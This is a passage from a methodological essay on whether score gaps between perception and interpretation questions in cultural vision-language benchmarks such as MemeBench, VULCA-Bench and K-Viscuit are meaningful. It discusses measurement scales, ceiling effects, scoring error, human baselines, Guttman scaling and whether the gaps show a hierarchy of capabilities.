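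Neither ranking is firm. The pilot's margin of error is about 4.8 points, and if Gemini-2.5-Pro had scored 2 points higher on L1–L2, its gap in log-odds would have been 2.01.

On MemeBench, the strongest model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, has a gap of 22.6 points between Visual and Knowledge, and the weakest, LLaVA-OV-8B-RL, has one of 14.6. In log-odds they are almost equal:

Gemini-3.1-Pro: ln(92.3 / 7.7) − ln(69.7 / 30.3) = 2.48 − 0.83 = 1.65

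LLaVA-OV-8B-RL: ln(18.8 / 81.2) − ln(4.2 / 95.8) = −1.46 − (−3.13) = 1.66

(The second line comes to 1.66 before rounding.)

### Log-odds are also a choice

We could also compare the two MemeBench models by ratios. Gemini-3.1-Pro fails Knowledge 3.9 times as often as it fails Visual, while LLaVA-OV-8B-RL fails it only 1.2 times as often. By that measure the strongest model has by far the larger gap. But Gemini-3.1-Pro passes Visual only 1.3 times as often as Knowledge, and LLaVA-OV-8B-RL passes it 4.5 times as often, which makes the weakest model's gap larger. The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the two ratios multiplied together, so here they cancel out:

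Gemini-3.1-Pro: 3.9 × 1.3 ≈ 5.2

LLaVA-OV-8B-RL: 1.2 × 4.5 ≈ 5.3

None of these scales is the true one. Log-odds would be the natural choice if every question at a level were equally hard and an improvement in the model always multiplied its odds of success by the same factor. Those conditions have not been tested on any benchmark here. A museum that has to correct wrong labels may reasonably prefer percentage points, because a gap of 22.6 points means about 23 more failures per hundred images.

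The choice of scale also affects how much a gap appears to grow with model size. On CulturalBind, Gemma 3 models lose accuracy when a concept's name is replaced with its picture. From the smallest model to the largest, this loss nearly doubles in points, hardly changes as a share of the original score, and grows by about half in log-odds, from 0.52 to 0.76.

The direction of a gap is safer. If perception is higher than interpretation in points, it is also higher in log-odds, and on any other scale that keeps scores in the same order. VisualBERT's gap on GD-VCR was slightly negative for Western scenes and positive for African ones, so rescaling can't make the two equal. (Sampling error still could.)

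### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that further improvement can't show. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Both limit how large a gap in points can be. On MemeBench, for example, LLaVA-OV-8B-RL's low Visual score limits the size of its gap.

Suppose a model keeps the same log-odds gap of 1.65 while it improves. Its gap in points first grows and then shrinks:

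| Perception | Interpretation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 4.3% | 14.5 |
| 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9 |
| 70.0% | 31.0% | 39.0 |
| 92.3% | 69.7% | 22.6 |
| 99.0% | 95.0% | 4.0 |

Someone might conclude that the model had nearly caught up on interpretation if they tested only the last two versions, or that it was falling behind if they tested only the first two.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness of exaggerating small differences near 0% and 100%. The people who took MemeBench passed Visual on 97% of memes and Knowledge on 90%, a gap of 7.0 points or 1.28 in log-odds. If they had passed Visual on 98%, the gap would have been 8.0 points or 1.69 in log-odds, and at 100% the log-odds gap would have been infinite.

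In multiple-choice tests, the floor is the guessing rate instead of zero, so any conversion to log-odds should correct for guessing first.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Questions at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty. De Leon and colleagues distinguish recognising a category, such as a castle, from recognising a particular instance, such as Windsor Castle. Both count as recognition, but perception scores will usually be higher on a benchmark that tests for categories.

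The size of the gap also depends on how knowledge is measured. On CulturalBind, Gemma 3 4B recognises 31.9% of the concepts from pictures. It can describe 54.2% of them when given the name, so recognition looks 22 points worse than knowledge. But it answers only 31.1% of the fact questions correctly, and by that measure recognition is 0.8 points better.

A gap can appear even when perception and interpretation questions have the same average difficulty. Suppose all the perception questions are equally hard and a model answers 90% of them correctly. Half the interpretation questions are easier than these by 2 in log-odds, and the other half are harder by 2. The model will get 98.5% of the easier half and 54.9% of the harder half, for an average of 77% and a gap of 13 points. A weak model that scores 10% on perception will average 23% on interpretation, so its gap is −13 points. Both gaps come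 entirely from the wider spread in difficulty among the interpretation questions.

This could explain part of the pattern on K-Viscuit, where the seven weakest models did better on knowledge and the two strongest did better on recognition. With four options and equal average difficulty, the gap should change sign at about 62.5%, halfway between chance (25%) and a perfect score. Idefics2-8B, whose gap is almost zero, scores about 64% on both types. GPT-4-Turbo doesn't fit, since it scores around 80% and still does better on knowledge. Results for each question would show whether the knowledge questions vary more in difficulty than the recognition questions.

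### When interpretation is harder to score

Scoring errors don't always cancel out. Yu and colleagues compared VULCA-Bench's keyword search with an independent check based on similarity of meaning. The two agreed on 94% of L1–L2 cases but only 81% of L3–L5 cases, partly because critics can discuss an idea without using the expected term. Reviewers also corrected the expert critiques more often at L5 (3.8%) than at L1–L2 (0.5%).

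If we treat every disagreement as a scoring error, and assume that the search is equally likely to miss a topic that is there and to find one that isn't, the observed score is

observed = true × (1 − error) + (1 − true) × error

A model that truly covers 90% of the topics at both levels would then score 85% on L1–L2 and 75% on L3–L5. The ten-point gap would come from the scoring alone. A model that truly covers 40% at both levels would score 41% and 44%, a small gap in the other direction. Random errors pull every score towards 50%, so they can enlarge a gap or hide one.

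The real errors are probably uneven. Expert reviewers judged only 78% of the keyword hits correct, so the search also counts topics that a critique doesn't properly discuss.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much the keyword lists can affect the result. GPT-4o covered 65.3% of topics in the pilot, but 99.8% when the researchers used only Chinese and Western art. They explain that these two traditions have better keyword lists. A score of 99.8% leaves almost no gap to measure, yet the experts' own critiques covered only 70% to 89% of L3–L5 topics. It is more likely that the keyword search is too generous than that GPT-4o is more thorough than the experts.

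Interpretation is sometimes as easy to score as perception. On MemeBench, Wang and colleagues found that two people agreed slightly less on Visual (kappa of 0.79) than on Knowledge (0.85). The checklists turn background knowledge into specific facts, while people can disagree about whether a description of a picture is complete. Experts agreed much less in the companion study to VULCA-Bench, where they rated the depth of an interpretation.

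### Comparing a model's gap with a human gap

If people also do worse on the interpretation questions than on the perception questions, some of a model's gap probably comes from the questions rather than the model. Subtracting the human gap from the model's could correct for this, but most benchmarks, including GD-VCR and K-Viscuit, don't provide a human gap.

In VULCA-Bench, the experts' critiques covered at least 93% of L1–L2 topics, compared with 70% to 89% at L3–L5, so part of the models' gap may reflect what critics normally choose to discuss. We can't subtract the experts' gap from the models' gap because annotators marked the topics in the expert critiques by hand, while a keyword search found those in the models' critiques. Running the same search on the expert critiques, which are public, would give a human gap on the same measure.

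Where human scores do exist, the result still depends on the scale. For ChinaHeritaQA, we can average the two recognition types and the five other types:

| | Recognition | Other types | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.0% | 75.3% | 18.8 | 1.64 |
| People | 80.0% | 59.9% | 20.1 | 0.99 |

In points, the model's gap is slightly smaller than the human one. In log-odds, it is much larger. (The human gap has a margin of error of about 10 points.)

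In MemeBench, every model's gap is at least twice as large as the human gap of 7.0 points. In log-odds, however, the human gap of 1.28 is larger than those of Gemini-3-Flash (1.17), Claude-Opus-5 (1.05) and GPT-5.6-Sol (0.76). The comparison in points therefore isn't enough to show that these three models are unusually weak on knowledge relative to their perception. People score higher than all three at both levels, whichever scale is used.

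### When two scores are comparable

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare results from different tests. Two versions of a mathematics exam measure the same skill, so boards can put them on one scale, usually by giving both groups of candidates some of the same questions. That doesn't work for a mathematics exam and a history exam. A student who scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in history may simply have taken a harder history paper.

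Benchmarks separate perception from interpretation because the two are supposed to differ, so their scores are as hard to compare directly as scores in mathematics and history. One solution is to compare each score with those of a reference group. A model that beats 90% of people on perception and 40% on interpretation is weaker at interpretation relative to people. This requires a broad sample of people who know the culture. MemeBench had two participants and ChinaHeritaQA had three, which is too few.

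Similar patterns across cultures don't make scores comparable either. Yu and colleagues found that coverage falls from L1 to L5 in much the same way in each of their traditions, with an average correlation of 0.96. But correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If coverage fell from 95% to 75% in one tradition and from 60% to 40% in another, in matching steps, the correlation would still be 1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not "formal psychometric calibration", which would estimate the difficulty of each item from many sets of answers.

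A score gap also depends on the construct validity of both tests, meaning whether each measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Background clues can raise a perception score, and hints in the wording can raise an interpretation score, without any change in the ability being tested.

Measuring the same ability by two methods can show whether the size of a gap depends on the method. In the companion study, the keyword search and the judge barely agreed on coverage, so a gap measured with one is weak evidence of the gap measured with the other.

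### What to report with a gap

A reader can't interpret "a gap of 30 points" without knowing how the researchers measured it. A useful report would include:

- Both scores for each model, with the number of questions and margins of error. Readers can then calculate the gap on another scale, and see whether either score is near a floor or ceiling.
- Results by question type and, ideally, for each question. This would show whether a few very hard questions produce most of the gap.
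- Whether both levels use the same images, how the researchers chose any wrong options, and what models score at each level without the images.
- How well the scorer agrees with people at each level, and how much the gap changes with another scorer.
- Human scores at both levels on the same questions, marked in the same way, with a description of who the people were.
- The prompt and its language. On ChinaHeritaQA, models did worse in English than in Chinese, with the largest drop when they had to pick the photograph of a named site. Asking in English therefore narrows the gap between that recognition task and the other question types.

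MemeBench already publishes most of this. It mainly lacks a test that gives models the captions without the pictures, which would show how much of each score came from reading the captions.

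## Whether a score gap shows a hierarchy of capabilities

Even a carefully measured gap shows only that a model got fewer interpretation questions right than perception questions. Yu and colleagues infer more from VULCA-Bench, describing its five layers of art criticism as "empirically separable" and placing interpretation in a higher tier than perception. That inference combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

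The most modest claim is that interpretation is harder than perception on average. A stronger claim is that interpretation depends on perception, so a model that misreads a picture can't explain it. The strongest is that interpretation is a different kind of capability, which a model could lack even if it perceives well. Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. Long division is harder than subtraction and depends on it, but both are arithmetic, while swimming and reading are different kinds of ability and neither depends on the other.

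### Why averages can't decide

Suppose a model answers one perception question and one interpretation question about each of 1,000 images. It gets 89% of the perception questions right and 58% of the interpretation questions, which is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores in the VULCA-Bench pilot. Two very different sets of results fit those averages:

| | Full dependence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
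| Both right | 580 | 516 |
| Only perception right | 310 | 374 |
| Only interpretation right | 0 | 64 |
| Neither right | 110 | 46 |

If interpretation depends fully on perception, the model never interprets an image correctly after misperceiving it. If the two are independent, it interprets 58% of images correctly whether or not it perceived them correctly, so it gets both questions right on 0.89 × 0.58 × 1,000 ≈ 516 images. The gap is 31 points in both cases. The same averages are also possible with up to 110 images on which only the interpretation is right.

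To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether a model perceived and interpreted the same images correctly. If the capabilities form a hierarchy, correct interpretations of misperceived images should be rare, after allowing for scoring errors, and improving perception should improve interpretation. If the two are also different kinds of capability, scores on many questions should separate into distinct groups.

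### Guttman's scale

In 1944, the social scientist Louis Guttman described the pattern of answers that a strictly ordered set of questions produces. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), a short note, reprints the key passages. Guttman drew a chart, called a scalogram, with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer. If the questions form a perfect scale, sorting the rows and columns arranges the marks for people's answers in a parallelogram.

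For example, anyone taller than 180 centimetres is also taller than 165 and 150. If we ask a person whether they are taller than each of these heights and they say yes twice, we know which two they said yes to. *Stochastic Guttman Order* describes the ideal scale as one where the number of items a person passes reveals exactly which ones they passed. With one perception question and one interpretation question, the only pattern that breaks the scale is getting the interpretation right and the perception wrong, which we can call a reversed pattern.

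Even a perfect scale wouldn't prove that one capability depends on another. Questions about height form a perfect scale because everyone taller than 180 centimetres is also taller than 150, but being taller than 150 isn't a skill that helps anyone reach 180. Guttman showed that the parallelogram appears when the answers are "simple functions of a single quantitative variable", such as height. A perfect scale could therefore come from one ability tested with easy and hard questions, so it doesn't support the claim that interpretation is a different kind of capability.

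Real data are never perfect, so Guttman measured how closely they fit:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / answers

His benchmark was 0.90, according to *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*. But the independent results above have only 64 reversed patterns among 2,000 answers. Counting each as one error gives a reproducibility of 0.97, although the two levels have nothing to do with each other. Kenny and Rubin (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, proposed ways to calculate how much reproducibility to expect by chance, including one that assumes independent items. For two questions, we can compare the reversed patterns directly with the number that independence would produce:

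dependence index = 1 − observed reversed patterns / expected reversed patterns

The index is 0 for independence and 1 for full dependence.

Scoring errors lower it. Suppose interpretation really does depend completely on perception, but the scorer gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, at random. Most of the false reversals come from the 580 images with two correct answers, when the scorer wrongly fails the perception answer, and from the 110 with two wrong answers, when it wrongly passes the interpretation:

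0.1 × 0.9 × (580 + 110) + 0.1 × 0.1 × 310 ≈ 65

That is about as many reversed patterns as independence would produce with perfect scoring. The errors also change the averages, which raises the number expected from independence to 106, and the index is 0.39 instead of 1. The index can therefore be moderate even when dependence is complete.

### Reversed patterns on MemeBench

MemeBench is the best source for finding reversed patterns because Wang and colleagues published how often each combination of its four verdicts occurred. These figures let us calculate how often a model passed Knowledge (the background) without passing Visual (the description) or Identity (the names). The percentages are shares of all the model's scored answers.

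| Model | Knowledge without Visual | Expected if independent | Knowledge without Identity | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.8% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 15.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 5.7% | 12.8% | 8.2% | 25.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 5.6% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 20.1% |

Knowledge without Visual occurs at about half the rate expected if the layers were independent, and Knowledge without Identity occurs at between a third and two fifths of its expected rate. So the layers are related, and background knowledge is more closely tied to naming the subject than to describing the picture.

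Judging errors could explain many of the remaining reversals. The two judges' combined verdicts had a kappa of 0.76 with human labels on Visual and 0.82 on Knowledge. If about half the answers pass, the judges were wrong on roughly 12% of Visual verdicts and 9% of Knowledge verdicts. At those error rates, about 8% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers would show a reversal even if Knowledge depended completely on Visual, and the actual figure is 7.8%. Some answers may also have failed Visual because the model left out something it had seen.

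However, results on the two layers could be related even if neither layer depends on the other. Suppose half the memes are easy, with pass rates of 90% for Visual and 80% for Knowledge, and half are hard, with rates of 50% and 20%. Within each half, the two verdicts are independent. Across all memes, 9% of answers will show a reversed pattern, compared with the 15% that independence would predict from the average pass rates. The index is 0.4 entirely because easy and hard memes are mixed.

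The data could separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues say they are releasing the models' answers and the judges' outputs, so a researcher could compare 26 models on the same meme. If the models that describe it correctly also explain its background more often, after allowing for each model's overall ability, the meme's difficulty can't explain the link.

Testing for a hierarchy with other benchmarks would take more work. TaiwanVQA and K-Viscuit ask both kinds of question about each photograph, so a table of paired answers would be enough, but the results discussed here are averages. VULCA-Bench's release contains its dataset, evaluation scripts and annotation tools but not the models' critiques, so a researcher would have to generate those again.

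*Do You See Me* (2025), which is not about culture, paired perception and reasoning questions about the same images. In several cases, models answered the reasoning question correctly but failed the perception question about a visual element supposedly crucial to that answer. Of the correct final answers, 29.0% came with a perception error in the model's written reasoning. Some of those errors may not have mattered to the answer, but a correct answer still doesn't prove that the model perceived the image accurately.

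### Does better perception improve interpretation?

Changing what a model perceives is a more direct test than looking for patterns in its answers. *Lost in Perception* (2026) has a suitable design, though its questions are about physics and geometry. Models answer each question under several conditions, including with no image, with the image, and with either a caption or a correct reference caption in place of the image. The score with the correct caption serves as an upper bound, because the model no longer has to perceive anything. The difference between that score and the score with the image measures how much poor perception lowered the model's performance.

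A model's score without the image also matters. On one physics benchmark, Gemini-2.5 Flash answered 44.0% of the questions correctly from the text alone, so even a large failure of perception could not have made it get those questions wrong.

For Wang Mian's scroll, the correct caption might describe dark, rough branches with pale five-petalled flowers and give the text of the inscription. It must omit the word "endurance" and any other interpretation. Whether it may say "plum" is harder to decide, because naming the flower takes knowledge as well as sight. Running the test with and without the name would show how much knowledge and sight each contribute.

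*VCU-Bridge* (2025) presents the strongest published argument for dependence. It tests models at three levels: perception, an intermediate "bridge" level, and connotation (what a picture implies beyond its literal content). Almost all models did substantially better on connotation when given their own answers from the lower levels as context. The paper concludes that connotation is "causally linked" to the lower levels.

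The experiment shows that the added context helps, but not that better perception would help. The context consists of the model's own answers, so it contains no new information about the picture. It may help by drawing attention to relevant details, or by dividing a difficult question into steps. A good check would be to give the model incorrect lower-level answers of the same length. If interpretation depends on perception, the model's connotation score should then fall.

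Correct answers at the three levels also look almost independent for one small model, Phi-3.5-Vision. On questions about implied meaning, it scored 84.25%, 84.00% and 71.50% on the three levels and got all three right 51.25% of the time. Independence would give 0.8425 × 0.84 × 0.715, or 50.6%. If a correct connotation answer always required correct answers at the lower levels, the figure would be 71.50%. Lucky guesses could hide some dependence, but probably not enough to explain a gap of about 20 points.

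Experiments on the cultural benchmarks have mostly varied whether a model has the right name, not how well it perceives the image. Supplying names or background as text improved performance on K-Viscuit and MemeBench. But when Nikandrou and colleagues taught models to produce the right name themselves, the models' other answers about the same pictures hardly changed.

These results support the view that interpretation depends on information about the subject, which a caption or a museum label can supply as well as perception can. Nobody has yet improved a model's perception of cultural images without changing its knowledge, then measured whether its interpretation improved.

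### One ability or two?

If interpretation is a different kind of capability from perception, some models should be good at perception and poor at interpretation, and others the reverse. Researchers can look for this pattern with factor analysis, which uses the scores of many models on many tasks to find groups of tasks on which scores rise and fall together. Each group may reflect an underlying ability, or factor.

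*DatBench* (2026) found two such groups in the scores of 26 vision-language models. The group it labels reasoning contains questions about charts, mathematics and general images. The group it labels perception contains reading text, judging spatial relations and interpreting diagrams. This is some evidence that the two differ, but the method always produces groups, even from fairly uniform data, and neither group is about culture. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 26 models. The one between mathematics and general questions is 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.89.

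Separate factors can also overlap a great deal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews similar work on language models. In one analysis of 29 models, a "comprehension" factor correlated at 0.51 with a "reasoning" factor and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In another study, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that contributed to every benchmark. Larger models tend to be better at most tasks, which makes separate abilities hard to detect.

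This is a problem on MemeBench, where the correlation between Visual and Knowledge scores across 26 models is 0.98. A single general ability could account for almost all the differences between models at both layers. But the models range from 8 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and over such a wide range even unrelated skills would probably improve together.

In CulturalBind, InternVL3.5 38B answered 38.9% of the fact questions correctly when given a concept's name, while Qwen3-VL 4B answered 32.4%. But Qwen3-VL 4B recognised more of the concepts from pictures, 34.6% against 25.7%. If both tasks depended on a single ability, the model with more of it should do at least as well on both. Knowing facts and recognising pictures must therefore be at least partly separate abilities, though these scores don't show that one is higher in a hierarchy than the other.

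Experiments with training data also suggest that visual perception and reasoning have different origins, which would make them different skills rather than levels of a hierarchy. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) finds that visual reasoning comes mainly from a model's earlier training on text, while perception depends more on later training with images. Removing training examples aimed at perception caused the largest drops on tests of text, charts and general images, while removing examples aimed at reasoning hardly affected those tests.

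*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a version of item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the full table of answers. It divides a model's ability into a base reasoning ability, one specific to images, one specific to text, and one for combining images and text. Applied to a cultural benchmark, this method could show whether models that do well on perception and factual recall still differ in how well they connect what is in an image to the relevant facts. It would need results for many models on the same questions with and without images, which neither TaiwanVQA nor MemeBench provides.

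### The best case for a hierarchy

One argument for a hierarchy is that the gap is consistent across models. All five models in the VULCA-Bench pilot, all 12 on TaiwanVQA and all 26 on MemeBench did worse on interpretation than on perception. In VULCA-Bench, coverage also falls from each layer to the next in every tradition. A gap found in so many models is unlikely to result from how one company trains its models.

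But every model on a benchmark is tested on the same questions. If the interpretation questions are harder, nearly every model will do worse on them, however many models are tested. On K-Viscuit and CultureVerse, many models did better on the knowledge or reasoning questions, so a gap that is consistent within one benchmark doesn't appear on all of them. Consistent gaps are good evidence that interpretation questions are harder on particular tests, but they don't support the other two claims.

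The better argument is that some meanings can't be worked out without identifying the subject. Panofsky gives the example of a painting by the seventeenth-century Venetian artist Francesco Maffei. It shows a young woman with a sword in one hand and a man's head on a platter in the other. An earlier publication identified her as Salome, who in the Bible receives the head of John the Baptist on a platter. But Salome didn't cut off the head herself, so she has no reason to carry a sword. Judith did behead her enemy Holofernes, but in her story the head goes into a sack.

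The sword fits Judith's story and the platter fits Salome's, but each object conflicts with the other story. Panofsky looked at earlier art and found several sixteenth-century paintings of Judith with a platter but none of Salome with a sword, so he concluded that the woman is Judith. A critic who misidentifies her will explain the wrong story, however much they know about it, and one who overlooks the sword may never notice that her identity is in doubt.

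This dependence is real, and the close link between Identity and Knowledge on MemeBench suggests that it applies to models too. But anyone who sees the sword and the platter has perceived everything necessary, and then needs knowledge of the two stories and of other paintings to tell Salome from Judith. The example supports the view that a correct interpretation has prerequisites that must be met in order, but it can be explained without a separate interpretive faculty.

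### Culture and knowledge in perception

A strict hierarchy also requires that perception can be completed before culture influences it. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*. Their position paper, which reports no experiments, draws on cultural studies, visual studies and semiotics (the study of signs). They cite psychological research in which East Asian viewers often paid more attention to context and relationships, while Western viewers focused on the main objects. They also cite evidence that native speakers of different languages frame the same image differently in their captions.

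If people differ in what they notice, a perception checklist isn't neutral either. If an annotator's checklist lists the main objects, a description that concentrates on the setting will score low, even if both are accurate. This could widen or narrow a score gap, and a benchmark could measure the effect by having people from several cultures write perception checklists for the same images.

The same image can also mean different things to different viewers. A photograph of a hand making a circle with thumb and forefinger can mean "OK" to an American, but Yadav and colleagues note that the gesture is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil. A model that describes the hand perfectly and answers "OK" will be marked right or wrong depending on whose interpretation is in the answer key. Yadav and colleagues recommend that people from the culture in question help write the prompts and judge the answers.

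Knowledge can guide recognition as well as follow from it. In Min and colleagues' example, the keys identify Saint Peter only to a viewer who already knows they are his attribute. Someone who didn't know that would have no reason to look for them. This is a problem for a hierarchy of capabilities, because failures at the upper level would also lower scores at the level below.

Panofsky warned that the operations he assigned to different strata merge in practice, although Yu and colleagues describe his method as an "ascending hierarchy".

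His account of how interpreters correct their mistakes explains why. A viewer needs the history of style to describe a picture correctly, as with the medieval city that seems to float in the air, but historians build that history by interpreting individual pictures. Panofsky calls this a circle, "though not a vicious, but a methodical one", and says that it occurs at all three strata. Interpreting the Maffei painting also involves going back and forth between what is visible and what it means. The sword and platter suggest two stories, each story makes one of the objects look out of place, and comparison with other paintings then settles who the woman is.

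Yadav and colleagues find Panofsky's levels useful for separating object labelling from deeper cultural competence. They also suggest an alternative without levels, which is to ask about a list of attributes: the object's type, visual properties, position, use, symbolism, social associations and how people make it. For a Philippine rice cake, the existing benchmark CVQA includes questions about its name and when people usually sell it. Yadav and colleagues would add questions about its colour, its religious significance, who typically prepares it, and whether it is homemade or mass-produced. Identifying the colour is clearly a matter of perception, and explaining the religious significance is a matter of interpretation, but there is no obvious reason to rank a question about who prepares the cake above or below one about when people sell it.
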